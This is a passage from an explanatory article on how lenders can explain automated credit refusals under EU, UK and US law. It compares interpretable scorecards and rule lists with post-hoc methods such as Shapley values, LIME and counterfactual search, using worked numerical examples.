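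The thresholds reveal part of the formula. Cutting utilisation by 33 points has the same effect as adding 66 months of history, so a competitor could work out that one point of utilisation counts as much as two months of history. The lender could blur this by writing "55 percent or less", which would still be true. It could not round up to 60 percent, because the model would still refuse the applicant at that level.

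Under the judgment, a lender that considers even this much a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a member state cannot fix in advance the outcome of a balancing that must be done case by case.

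### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, credit law has also given EU consumers a right to an explanation. Member states had until November 2025 to write the new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) into national law. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many buy-now-pay-later plans, but not mortgages.

The directive applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay and mention any automated processing, the right to a human assessment and how to contest the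 decision.

A lender might therefore avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a loan officer seriously consider each file, but under the directive it would still owe an explanation to any consumer who asks for one. Unlike US law, the directive does not require the lender to list specific reasons.

It does require the lender to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and it bars the use of data from social networks and sensitive data such as health records. The example model contains no income, so a European lender could not rely on it alone. The lender would have to add a check of income and expenses and cover it in the letter. A human reviewer would then have more to consider than the four facts that produced the 17.7 percent.

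### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates the AI system itself. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, and requires documentation, logging and human oversight, among other duties. Some high-risk categories allow exceptions for minor procedural tools, but never for systems that profile people, as credit models do.

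The Act covers only AI systems, and the example model may not be one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system exclude some traditional uses of logistic regression, but it is debatable whether they exclude a scorecard whose coefficients are fitted to data on past borrowers. A boosted-tree model or neural network would clearly count.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, explain which AI systems the credit category covers. The table summarises the main cases.

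| Intended use of the system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring applicants for loans, mortgages or higher card limits | Yes |
| Producing a bureau score that a lender, landlord or phone company uses | Yes |
| Setting the interest rate only | No |
| Assessing creditworthiness and setting the rate in one system | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No |
| Scoring applicants only for premium cards or holiday loans | No |
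| Choosing personalised marketing offers | No, if it plays no part in the credit assessment |
| Monitoring existing loans solely for internal prudential purposes | No |
| Calculating the bank's capital requirements only | No |

The Act's distinction between estimating risk and setting prices may be hard to defend. A lender could use one system to estimate an applicant's risk and another to turn that estimate into a 30 percent interest rate, and the high-risk duties would apply only to the first. For many borrowers the rate matters as much as the approval. Monitoring raises a similar problem. A model that only warns the bank about existing borrowers falls outside those duties, but if the bank also uses it to decide whose card limit to raise, it is no longer used solely for monitoring.

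The fraud exception covers systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud, such as software that spots forged payslips or identity documents. These systems stay outside the high-risk category even if the lender feeds their output into the credit assessment. If a fraud tool wrongly flagged our applicant's bank statement and the lender refused on that basis, the applicant could still use the GDPR, but not the protections that come with high-risk status. Anti-money-laundering tools do not qualify for the exception, but they usually fall outside the category anyway because they do not assess creditworthiness.

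### The delay and the right to an explanation in Article 86

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The law firm Arthur Cox gives 7 May 2026 as the date of the agreement in principle to delay them, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

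For credit scoring, the main high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Private lenders' systems in service before then stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore introduce a new black-box model in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The effect of this exemption depends on how often lenders redesign their models and on what counts as a significant change.

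The Act also contains a right to an explanation in *Article 86*, and the Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the current text. The right applies when a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, takes a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system. A person affected by the decision can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

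Article 86 may have little effect on lending before December 2027. On paper it has applied since 2 August 2026, because the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter and Article 86 is in the ninth. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, and the exemption for existing systems covers the whole regulation, not just the postponed duties. A refused applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably face both objections.

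Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Before the Act was adopted, a contributor to the research programme AlgoSoc argued that the article could still be useful even if the GDPR already contained a right to an explanation. The CJEU has since confirmed that the GDPR does contain one. Article 86 still adds something where a person makes the decision with the help of a model, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. The Consumer Credit Directive now does much the same for ordinary loans, so for credit decisions Article 86 will mostly matter for mortgages. Outside lending, it will mostly matter for cases like CK's phone contract, but where a member of staff makes the decision.

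Article 86 may leave a gap for bureau scores because it requires the deployer to have taken the decision. Under the Commission's draft, a bureau can be the deployer of a scoring system while a lender uses the score. The lender could then argue that it did not deploy the system, and the bureau that it did not take the decision. The CJEU closed a very similar gap in the SCHUFA case by treating the score as a decision, and could do the same here.

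*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU gave the GDPR right the same purpose, so a letter that satisfies the second judgment would probably satisfy Article 86 too if it also explained how the loan officer used the score.

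### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, then loosened the rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, a British lender no longer has to show that a fully automated refusal was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. It can rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, but it must tell the applicant about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

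A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. In judging this, the lender must consider how far profiling determined the result. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. A loan officer who approves every refusal the model suggests would probably not count as meaningfully involved, although the Act does not define how much an officer must do.

Our applicant's rights are, in practice, close to those under the GDPR, including the right to meaningful information about the logic. The change matters more to credit bureaus. In the EU, a bureau needs one of the three exceptions if lenders draw strongly on its scores. In the UK, even if a court ruled that such a score was itself a decision, the bureau would usually need only to provide the safeguards.

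British courts may take the two CJEU judgments into account but do not have to follow them, so it remains open whether a bureau's score can count as a decision in the UK and whether a bare formula would be an adequate answer. The UK also has no counterpart to Article 86 or to the new directive's right to an explanation. If a British loan officer considered the 17.7 percent alongside other evidence and then refused the loan, the applicant would have no clear right to learn how the model had produced that figure.

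## Models that can be read directly

Lenders can take most of these explanations straight from the calculation if they use a model that a person can follow from inputs to output. The definition of a readable model varies by field. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that builders usually make a model interpretable by constraining its form so that it is useful to someone or respects expert knowledge. For a credit file, those constraints mean few terms, inputs with a plain meaning, and effects that can be added together or that run in a known direction. She describes a spectrum from models that show how all the inputs work together to models with only a light constraint.

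### The example model in points

To turn log-odds into points, a lender chooses how many points double the odds of repayment and which score stands for which odds. The documentation of *scaled.score*, a function in a credit-risk package for the programming language R, gives common defaults: 20 points double the odds, and 600 points mean 50 repayers for every defaulter. Doubling the odds changes the log-odds by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so one unit of log-odds is worth 20 ÷ 0.693 = 28.9 points. The score is then 487.1 minus 28.9 times the log-odds of default. For our applicant, it works out like this:

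| Input | Applicant's value | Points per unit | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | | 617 |
| Card utilisation (percent) | 90 | −0.58 | −52 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −23.1 | −23 |
| Credit inquiries | 4 | −4.3 | −17 |
| Months of history | 24 | +0.29 | +7 |
| Total | | | 532 |

The 10 percent cutoff falls at about 551 points, so the applicant is 19 short. A loan officer can now see without a calculator that removing the missed payment would add enough points (23), while removing all four inquiries would add only 17. Compared with the average applicant, this applicant loses 34.6 points for the utilisation gap of 1.2, 27.7 for the short history, 18.5 for the missed payment and 13.0 for the inquiries. The reasons stay in the same order as before because the conversion multiplies every gap by the same number.

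According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), the bands in commercial scorecards make the inputs more stable over time and the card easier to read.

Rounding a model's weights can seriously distort its scores. Suppose a lender wanted a scorecard that a clerk could add up in whole numbers, with each point worth 0.2 log-odds of risk. Ten percent of utilisation would be exactly 1 point and a missed payment exactly 4, but a year of history would be worth 0.6 and round to 1. Someone with ten years of history would have 4 points too many taken off their risk score, enough to cancel out a missed payment. Rudin reports that rounding a finished regression tends to give inaccurate models, and favours programs such as RiskSLIM, which search directly for the best small whole-number weights.

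A three-digit score does not show that the model behind it can be read directly. The output of machine-learning models can also be converted to log-odds and then to points, as *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) describes.

### Replacing the straight line with a curve

The example formula charges the same 0.02 for every extra percent of utilisation, whether the customer goes from 5 to 6 or from 95 to 96. An additive model drops that restriction. It still sums one term per input, but each term is a curve that the program learns from data:

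log-odds of default = constant + f₁(utilisation) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(inquiries) + f₄(months of history)

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves with small decision trees that each use only one input. The program cycles through the inputs repeatedly, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* explains that it learns so little at each step that the order of the inputs hardly matters. Adding up all the trees for one input gives a single curve made of small steps, which the lender can plot.

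An invented curve for utilisation might compare with the straight line as follows.

| Utilisation (percent) | Straight line | Learned curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 90 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The curve assigns a slightly higher risk to an unused card than to a lightly used one, which a straight line can't do. If the other terms stay the same, our applicant's log-odds rise from −1.54 to −1.24 and the estimated probability of default from 17.7 to 22.4 percent. The advice also changes. Removing the missed payment would no longer be enough to reverse the refusal, because the estimate would still be 11.5 percent. Cutting utilisation to 60 percent, which narrowly failed under the straight line, would now reverse it by lowering the estimate to 8.0 percent.

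The lender can still calculate the reasons exactly by subtracting the baseline's contribution from the applicant's, but it has to average the contributions rather than the inputs. Suppose three-quarters of applicants use 10 percent of their limits and the rest use 90. Average utilisation is 30 percent, as before, but the average contribution is 0.6, while the curve at 30 percent gives 0.3. The correct gap for our applicant is 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5, or 43 points. EBMs centre each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, but lenders usually train on people they accepted, so a lender using the all-applicants baseline would have to centre the curves again.

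A sum of separate curves misses effects that depend on a combination of inputs, as in the earlier boosted-tree example, where a missed payment and utilisation above 80 percent added 1.0 together and nothing alone. Builders can add a table for a pair of inputs. In this example it would have four cells, three of them zero, and the notice could name the combination as one reason. With 23 inputs there are 253 possible pairs, so builders usually fit the single curves first and then add the pairs that most reduce the remaining error. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes this procedure.

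### Short rule lists

A rule list replaces the sum with a few conditions that the lender checks in order. One for the example might be:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year and uses more than 80 percent of their limits, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if they have six or more recent inquiries, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if their history is under 12 months and they use more than 50 percent of their limits, refuse.
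4. Otherwise, approve.

Our applicant fails the first rule, and that rule is the reason for the refusal. The lender needs no baseline, so the problem of two lawful notices with different first reasons does not arise. The drawback is that the rules have sharp cutoffs. The same applicant would pass at 79 percent utilisation, and so would someone at 100 percent with no missed payment and a long history. A lender could attach a default rate to each rule, but would then have only four rates for setting prices.

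A computer can search for the best rule list. Rudin's example is CORELS, a program that minimises the share of past cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01 and 10,000 past borrowers, an extra rule has to classify at least 100 more of them correctly. On data about rearrests in Florida, CORELS found the best list, which had three rules, in under a minute. Rudin reports that it was as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use and that has more than 130 inputs. Rule lists suit credit files less well, because most of the inputs are continuous amounts.

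### Boosted trees with a required direction

A lender that wants to keep boosted trees can at least control whether predicted risk can rise or fall as each input increases. It gives the training program a sign for each input, in our case plus for utilisation, missed payments and inquiries, and minus for months of history. While building a tree, the program rejects any split that would, for example, give the side with more inquiries a lower risk, and it limits the values further down the tree so that later splits can't reverse that order.

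Without monotonic constraints, a quirk in the data might make seven inquiries look safer than six, so an applicant could improve their score by applying for more credit. The constraints also make some explanations more reliable. If a lender tells an applicant that 57 percent utilisation would have been enough, a constrained model will also accept any lower figure.

These constraints do not make the model readable. It still has hundreds of trees, and the size of each effect depends on the rest of the file, so the lender needs a separate method to rank the reasons. A constraint can also be wrong. The rule that risk must rise with utilisation would flatten the learned curve above, and the model would no longer capture the extra risk of unused cards.

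Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotonicity constraints reduce predictive performance by training models with and without them on five public datasets, using three boosting programs. Averaged across the programs, AUC fell by 0.1 to 2.4 percent of its unconstrained value, depending on the dataset. The largest drop was on a set of about 10,500 Polish company records, with 41 of 64 inputs constrained. The squared error of the predicted probabilities also rose by about 13 percent on that set, which matters to a lender with a fixed cutoff. A set of 150,000 consumer borrowers is more relevant to a large consumer lender, and AUC fell by 0.2 percent there with six of ten inputs constrained. The drop was even smaller on the largest dataset, which has over a million loans, but Koklev constrained only three inputs there.

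### Rudin's case for using only readable models

Rudin argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of using black-box models and explaining them afterwards.

Rudin holds that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful inputs. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why. Two people with identical credit files can have different outcomes, so no model predicts perfectly and many different models come close to the best achievable accuracy. If that set of models is large, it probably contains a simple one. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported in a 2001 exchange that a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. This fits the theory, though it was one dataset at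 a company that sold scorecards. "Simple" here includes additive models and carefully optimised trees, so the argument does not justify the straight lines in our example formula.

The condition that inputs be meaningful is important because a lender could otherwise match a black box's performance with a scorecard built on elaborate engineered inputs, such as the ratio between a six-month balance trend and its two-year variability. Applicants could add up the points but would learn nothing from them. Rudin argues that creating meaningful inputs is part of the work, and that it is worthwhile because people who understand a model find mistakes in the data. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent, while interpreting the results and reworking the data brought significant gains. This is a good reason to look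 for readable inputs, but it doesn't show that they always exist, especially when a lender starts from raw transaction records.

Rudin also argues that after-the-fact explanations cannot match a black-box model completely. If one did, the lender could use the explanation as its model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten. A readable model needs no separate explanation, because readers can see exactly how it reaches each decision.

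Correlated inputs make this less reassuring. If the example model used utilisation this month and last month, and the two were almost always equal, weights of 0.02 and 0, 0.01 and 0.01, or 0.05 and −0.03 would all give nearly the same predictions. With the last pair, high utilisation last month would count in the applicant's favour. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, reduce such self-cancelling effects by penalising correlated contributions during training, with little loss of accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues point out that if two inputs are identical, the penalised model keeps one arbitrarily.

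Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage because experts can choose the most sensible of several equally accurate models. That is true for the lender, but the reason given to an applicant, even if exact, may reflect a choice that the data did not determine. A monotonic constraint would exclude the weight of −0.03 but could not decide between the other two pairs. Black-box models have the same ambiguity, and their explanations may also contain errors, so this objection weakens Rudin's claim but is not a reason to prefer black-box models.

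People can also check a readable model and combine it with what they know. A loan officer who sees that the example formula ignores income can take a recent pay rise into account. With a black box, the officer may not know whether the score already reflects the rise.

This advantage shrinks as the model grows, because nobody can keep 300 curves in mind. Rudin replies that individual reasons can stay short even when the model is long. If a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, it need only show the applicant the condition they met. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes a similar approach for additive models whose curves are small neural networks. The method searches for the smallest set of inputs that provably keeps the prediction the same while the other inputs vary within set limits. The tests included credit data from FICO.

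Short reasons help the applicant much more than the validator, who still has to examine every curve or condition. They can also mislead the applicant. Someone who met three conditions for refusal but was shown only one would be refused again after fixing it. A model with hundreds of terms therefore keeps the exactness of a small one but is much harder to read.

Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Companies may object that a readable model is easy to copy and to game. Rudin accepts that secrecy is profitable, but answers that gaming is a sign of bad design, because whatever raises a credit score should also make the person more creditworthy. Utilisation does not meet this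 standard because, as the first section showed, our applicant would pass if card issuers doubled the limits, with no change in debt. The weaker proposal avoids most of this difficulty, since a lender could report a scorecard's accuracy without publishing the scorecard.

### The 2018 FICO challenge

In April 2018, FICO (2018) announced a public contest in explainable machine learning with several universities. It supplied anonymised records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for home-equity credit lines. Each record had 23 inputs from credit-bureau data, and entrants had to predict whether the person would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half of the applicants did, far more than in an ordinary loan book. FICO also wanted the predicted risk to rise or fall consistently with certain inputs.

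Rudin later wrote that the organisers had told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Her group instead entered a readable model. Chen, Lin and colleagues' *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which describes that entry, says more cautiously that the guidelines asked for explanations but did not necessarily require a readable model.

The model sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. A points table gives each group a risk estimate, and a weighted sum of the ten estimates gives the final probability. For example, one input, an external risk estimate, adds 1.799 if it is below 64 and subtracts 1.094 if it is above 80. The team made a web page where users could enter a file and follow every step.

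*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.806 for this design and 0.800 for XGBoost on the same banded inputs, a gap well within the variation between test samples. A single points table without the ten groups reached 0.805, so the grouping made the model easier to discuss but barely more accurate.

The entry also illustrates some of the objections. The external risk estimate combines other risk markers, so part of this readable model depends on a score whose calculation is not shown. For one demonstration applicant with an estimated risk of 95.2 percent, the four listed factors included an average account age of 48 months or less and one of 69 months or less. Both are thresholds on the same input, so a lender that copied the list into a notice would waste one of its four reasons.

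FICO tested how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the prediction, and how long the explanations took to read. It then gave its top prize to another team, and Rudin's group received a separate recognition award.

### Readable credit models in 2026

Researchers have since tried to make readable models shorter or more flexible. In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) boost trees that each split the data once, then merge the trees that use the same threshold into a points table that a person can add up by hand. Across four classification tasks the tables averaged 17 rules, compared with 41 for AutoScore, an existing tool. On the FICO data the method produced the shortest table but was less accurate, with an AUC of 0.776 compared with 0.789 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.801 for XGBoost. They tuned XGBoost but left their own method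 on fixed settings, which may explain part of the gap.

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* keeps a logistic scorecard and adds a separate nonlinear correction, whose weight depends on how uncertain the scorecard is about the applicant. It also calculates how much of each prediction remains readable. Lenders would need to use that figure with care. Suppose the scorecard gave an applicant log-odds of default of −2.4, a probability of 8.3 percent, and the correction added 0.4, raising the probability to 11.9 percent and leading the lender to refuse. Most of the prediction would come from the readable scorecard, but the correction alone would have caused the refusal, and the notice to the applicant would have to explain that.

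## Explanations computed after the fact

If nobody can read a lender's model, the lender needs a separate method to find the reasons for a refusal. Three common methods are Shapley values, local surrogate models and counterfactual search. Each runs the model on altered copies of the applicant's record and compares the outputs. A lender can therefore use them on a vendor's model without seeing its trees or weights, but the reasons depend on which altered copies the method uses.

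### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For a credit model, the inputs are the team, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's log-odds of default and those of a baseline applicant. The calculation starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch adds. When inputs act together, the amounts depend on the order, so each input's Shapley value is its average over every possible order:

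φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! ÷ K! ] × [ v(S with k) − v(S) ]

K is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input k. The term v(S) is the rise in log-odds when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and the rest keep their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before k.

Suppose a missed payment and high utilisation matter mainly together, adding 0.1 to the log-odds if only one is present and 0.6 if both are.

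| Order of switching | Missed payment adds | High utilisation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then utilisation | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Utilisation, then missed payment | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With two inputs, the fraction in the formula is always ½, so each value is ½ × (0.1 − 0) + ½ × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.3, and the two add up to the full 0.6. But an applicant who corrected just one of the problems would remove 0.5.

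This affects the list of principal reasons. Suppose the same applicant also has recent inquiries that add 0.4 to the log-odds and a short credit history that adds 0.35, and neither interacts with anything else. If the baseline applicant's log-odds are −3.1, this applicant's are −1.75, a default probability of 14.8 percent, so a lender with the 10 percent cutoff refuses the application.

| Factor | Shapley value | Estimate after correcting only this | New decision |
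|---|---|---|---|
| Recent inquiries | 0.40 | 10.4% | Refuse |
| Short history | 0.35 | 10.9% | Refuse |
| Missed payment | 0.30 | 9.5% | Approve |
| High utilisation | 0.30 | 9.5% | Approve |

A lender that gave two reasons would name the two factors whose correction would not have changed the decision, while one that gave four would list all four factors but put the inquiries first.

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed this way of choosing reasons. The bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, object that the method can hide the factors an applicant most needs to check. If the missed payment above were a credit bureau's mistake, a notice with two reasons would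 give the applicant no cause to look for the error.

Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that ranking factors by how much correcting each one would lower the score also has a problem. If a model adds 0.6 when either or both of two factors are present, an applicant with both gains nothing by correcting only one, so this ranking would give both factors zero. Shapley values would give each 0.3. A lender could avoid choosing between the methods by naming the pair as one reason, but it would first have to find out which inputs interact.

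An exact calculation needs one score for every possible set of inputs, which is 16 scores for the example model and more than a billion for a model with 30 inputs. If the model contains only effects of pairs, and the lender can separate them, Nair and colleagues' method needs only four scores per pair, or 1,740 for 30 inputs. For more general models, the widely used SHAP software provides faster approximations.

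### Local surrogate models

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses a simpler model to approximate the black box near one applicant's record. It generates many altered copies of the record, scores each one with the black box, and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The lender reads the reasons from the formula's coefficients.

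The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. In the earlier boosted-tree model, a missed payment and utilisation above 80 percent together add 1.0 to the log-odds. The applicant has missed a payment and uses 90 percent of their limits. If utilisation in the copies ranges from 85 to 95 percent, all of them get the extra 1.0, so the fitted formula gives utilisation no weight and the lender leaves it off the list. If it ranges from 60 to 100 percent, the copies below the threshold score much lower, so utilisation gets a clear positive weight.

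Nair and colleagues argue that LIME is poorly suited to explaining refusals. A lender has to explain the whole difference between the applicant and someone it would accept, but LIME fits a linear model around the applicant, and that model may be badly wrong further away.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the record that would reverse the decision. The program tries changes, scores each altered record, and keeps the closest one that passes. The lender has to exclude impossible changes, such as a lower age, and decide how to measure "smallest". For our applicant, the lender would have to compare 33 points of utilisation with one missed payment, which have no common unit.

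*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study of explanation tools done with FinRegLab, describes how several companies looked for changes that could get a refused applicant approved. One company took the four inputs with the largest positive Shapley values among those a person could change within a year, and moved all four by the same number of percentiles until the estimated risk fell to the cutoff. If that took a larger change than people in the data had made in a year, the company reported that no path to approval existed. Another company looked for a group of approved applicants whose position seemed attainable and gave the refused applicant that group's median values.

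A counterfactual shows what the model would do with a different record, which may not match what happens when someone acts on it. For example, a person who pays off a credit card with a personal loan lowers their utilisation but raises their loan balance, which may count against them in the model.

### Five qualities that can conflict

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computed. It is stable if the applicant gets the same reasons when the lender repeats the calculation or retrains the model. It is specific if it identifies the fact that affected the decision, for example "you used 90 percent of your card limits" rather than "credit history". It is comprehensible if the recipient can understand it, and useful if it shows them how to get a different result.

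Explanations that are easier to understand are often less faithful to the model. If 60 inputs each contributed 0.025 to a gap of 1.5 log-odds, a notice with four reasons would account for 7 percent of the gap. More specific reasons can also be less stable. A model with five nearly identical measures of utilisation may rely on this month's figure in one version and last month's in the next, so the precise reason changes while "high card utilisation" would have stayed the same.

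Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, studied the conflict between faithfulness and usefulness. They score each input by the share of permitted changes to it that would reverse the refusal. For our applicant, 58 of the 90 whole-number utilisation values below 90 percent would lead to approval, so utilisation scores 0.64. The missed payment scores 1, because the only possible change is to remove it, and that would lead to approval. Inquiries score 0. Credit history also scores 0 if the applicant has a year to improve, because it would reach only 36 months, which is still far too short.

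In one case, an XGBoost model trained on public lending data refused a person credit, and the four inputs with the largest Shapley values did not show how the person could reverse the decision. Some, such as age, were beyond the person's control. Changing others, including card utilisation, to any permitted value would not have reversed the refusal. Only changes to monthly income and the use of multiple credit lines could have done so, and neither input was among the four.

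A lender could list the most responsive inputs instead, but it might then omit a factor that counted heavily. The US commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, even one the applicant can't change. Cheon and colleagues also suggest withholding explanations from people the model would refuse whatever they changed, and alerting developers or regulators instead. Alerting them is a good idea, but a US lender must still give such applicants the reasons. To give the required reasons and also tell applicants what would help, a lender could send the principal reasons with a separate note on useful changes.

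Even faithfulness has competing definitions. One test removes the factors listed in a notice and measures how far the score falls. Another keeps only those factors and measures how much of the score remains. In the four-factor example above, where the applicant's log-odds are 1.35 above the baseline, a different notice scores best on each test.

| Factors named in the notice | Fall when the lender removes them | Amount left when it keeps only them |
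|---|---|---|
| Inquiries and short history | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Inquiries and missed payment | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The removal test favours the notice with the missed payment, because removing the missed payment also removes its joint effect with the short history. The other test favours the notice with the short history, because a missed payment adds little by itself. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three published tests can disagree like this about the same pair of explanations. They attribute the disagreement to the explanations, since a list of factors does not show whether the lender means that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. A lender that reports a faithfulness score should therefore state which test it used and why that test suits the notice.

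### Why methods disagree

The choice of comparison group alone can change the main reason given for a refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* reports a simulation in which the true risk of every applicant is known. In each of five runs, the researchers compared each of 400 sampled refused applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed. The main reason changed for 32 percent of the sample when they drew those 50 from the narrow passers the model's trees treated most like the applicant instead of from all narrow passers. Errors in the model mattered much less. With the same comparison group, the fitted model and the true formula gave the same main reason 93 percent of the time.

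One refused applicant in the simulation had a seriously overdue account and used 53 percent of their card limits. When the applicant was compared with applicants who narrowly passed, who also averaged 53 percent, the overdue account contributed 1.87 log-odds to the gap and card use slightly reduced it. When the comparison was with the most similar applicants who passed, all of whom had fallen behind on an account and who averaged 27 percent, card use contributed 1.14 log-odds and the overdue account only 0.61. This was the most extreme case of its kind in that run.

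When a third of the leading reasons change, a US lender might struggle to defend the second comparison as "substantially similar" to the commentary's baseline of applicants who just passed.

Explanations can also differ when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model gives this month's utilisation a weight of 0.02 and ignores last month's, and the two figures are almost always equal. The applicant's utilisation is 90 percent and the average is 30, which adds 1.2 to the model's output relative to the average. One version of Shapley values fills in a missing input from its usual relationship with the others. Since either month's figure can be used to predict the other, this version gives each 0.6. Another version fills in missing inputs without regard to the others and gives this month's figure the full 1.2.

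Only the second result is safe for a US notice, which must describe factors the lender scored. But computing it requires scoring records that hardly ever occur, such as 90 percent this month and 30 percent last month, and a boosted-tree model may behave erratically on them. Some records are impossible, because utilisation is balance divided by limit and changing one of the three alone makes them inconsistent. Lenders can avoid such records by switching all three together and reporting them as one factor.

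Random sampling adds noise. In the four-factor example, inquiries lead short history by 0.40 to 0.35. If sampling gave each figure an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, about one run in four would reverse their order. A lender can fix the random seed to get the same list every time, but that doesn't make the reasons more accurate. Retraining the model can also reorder the reasons. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) tests for this by training a card-default model 100 times from different random seeds and comparing the ranks of the inputs. A lender could run the same check before relying on a ranking.

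For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants. The methods disagreed more on the German loans, which had 20 inputs, than on criminal-justice records, which had seven. The methods also disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression.

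The team also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86 percent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. A lender that settles disagreements this way would have trouble showing that its reasons are accurate. People can also manipulate explanation tools to mislead.

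*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could make reasons more stable, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can make the same mistake. Lenders still need to test explanations against the model.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford tests

Blattner and Spiess ran such tests on US credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They took 3,000 credit card applicants whom an XGBoost model put above a 10 percent probability of default, the same cutoff as in the worked example. Companies that sell explanation tools, and the research team using open-source software, had to name the four inputs that drove each refusal. They did this for several models, including a logistic regression and two models with hundreds of inputs each, an XGBoost model and a neural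 network.

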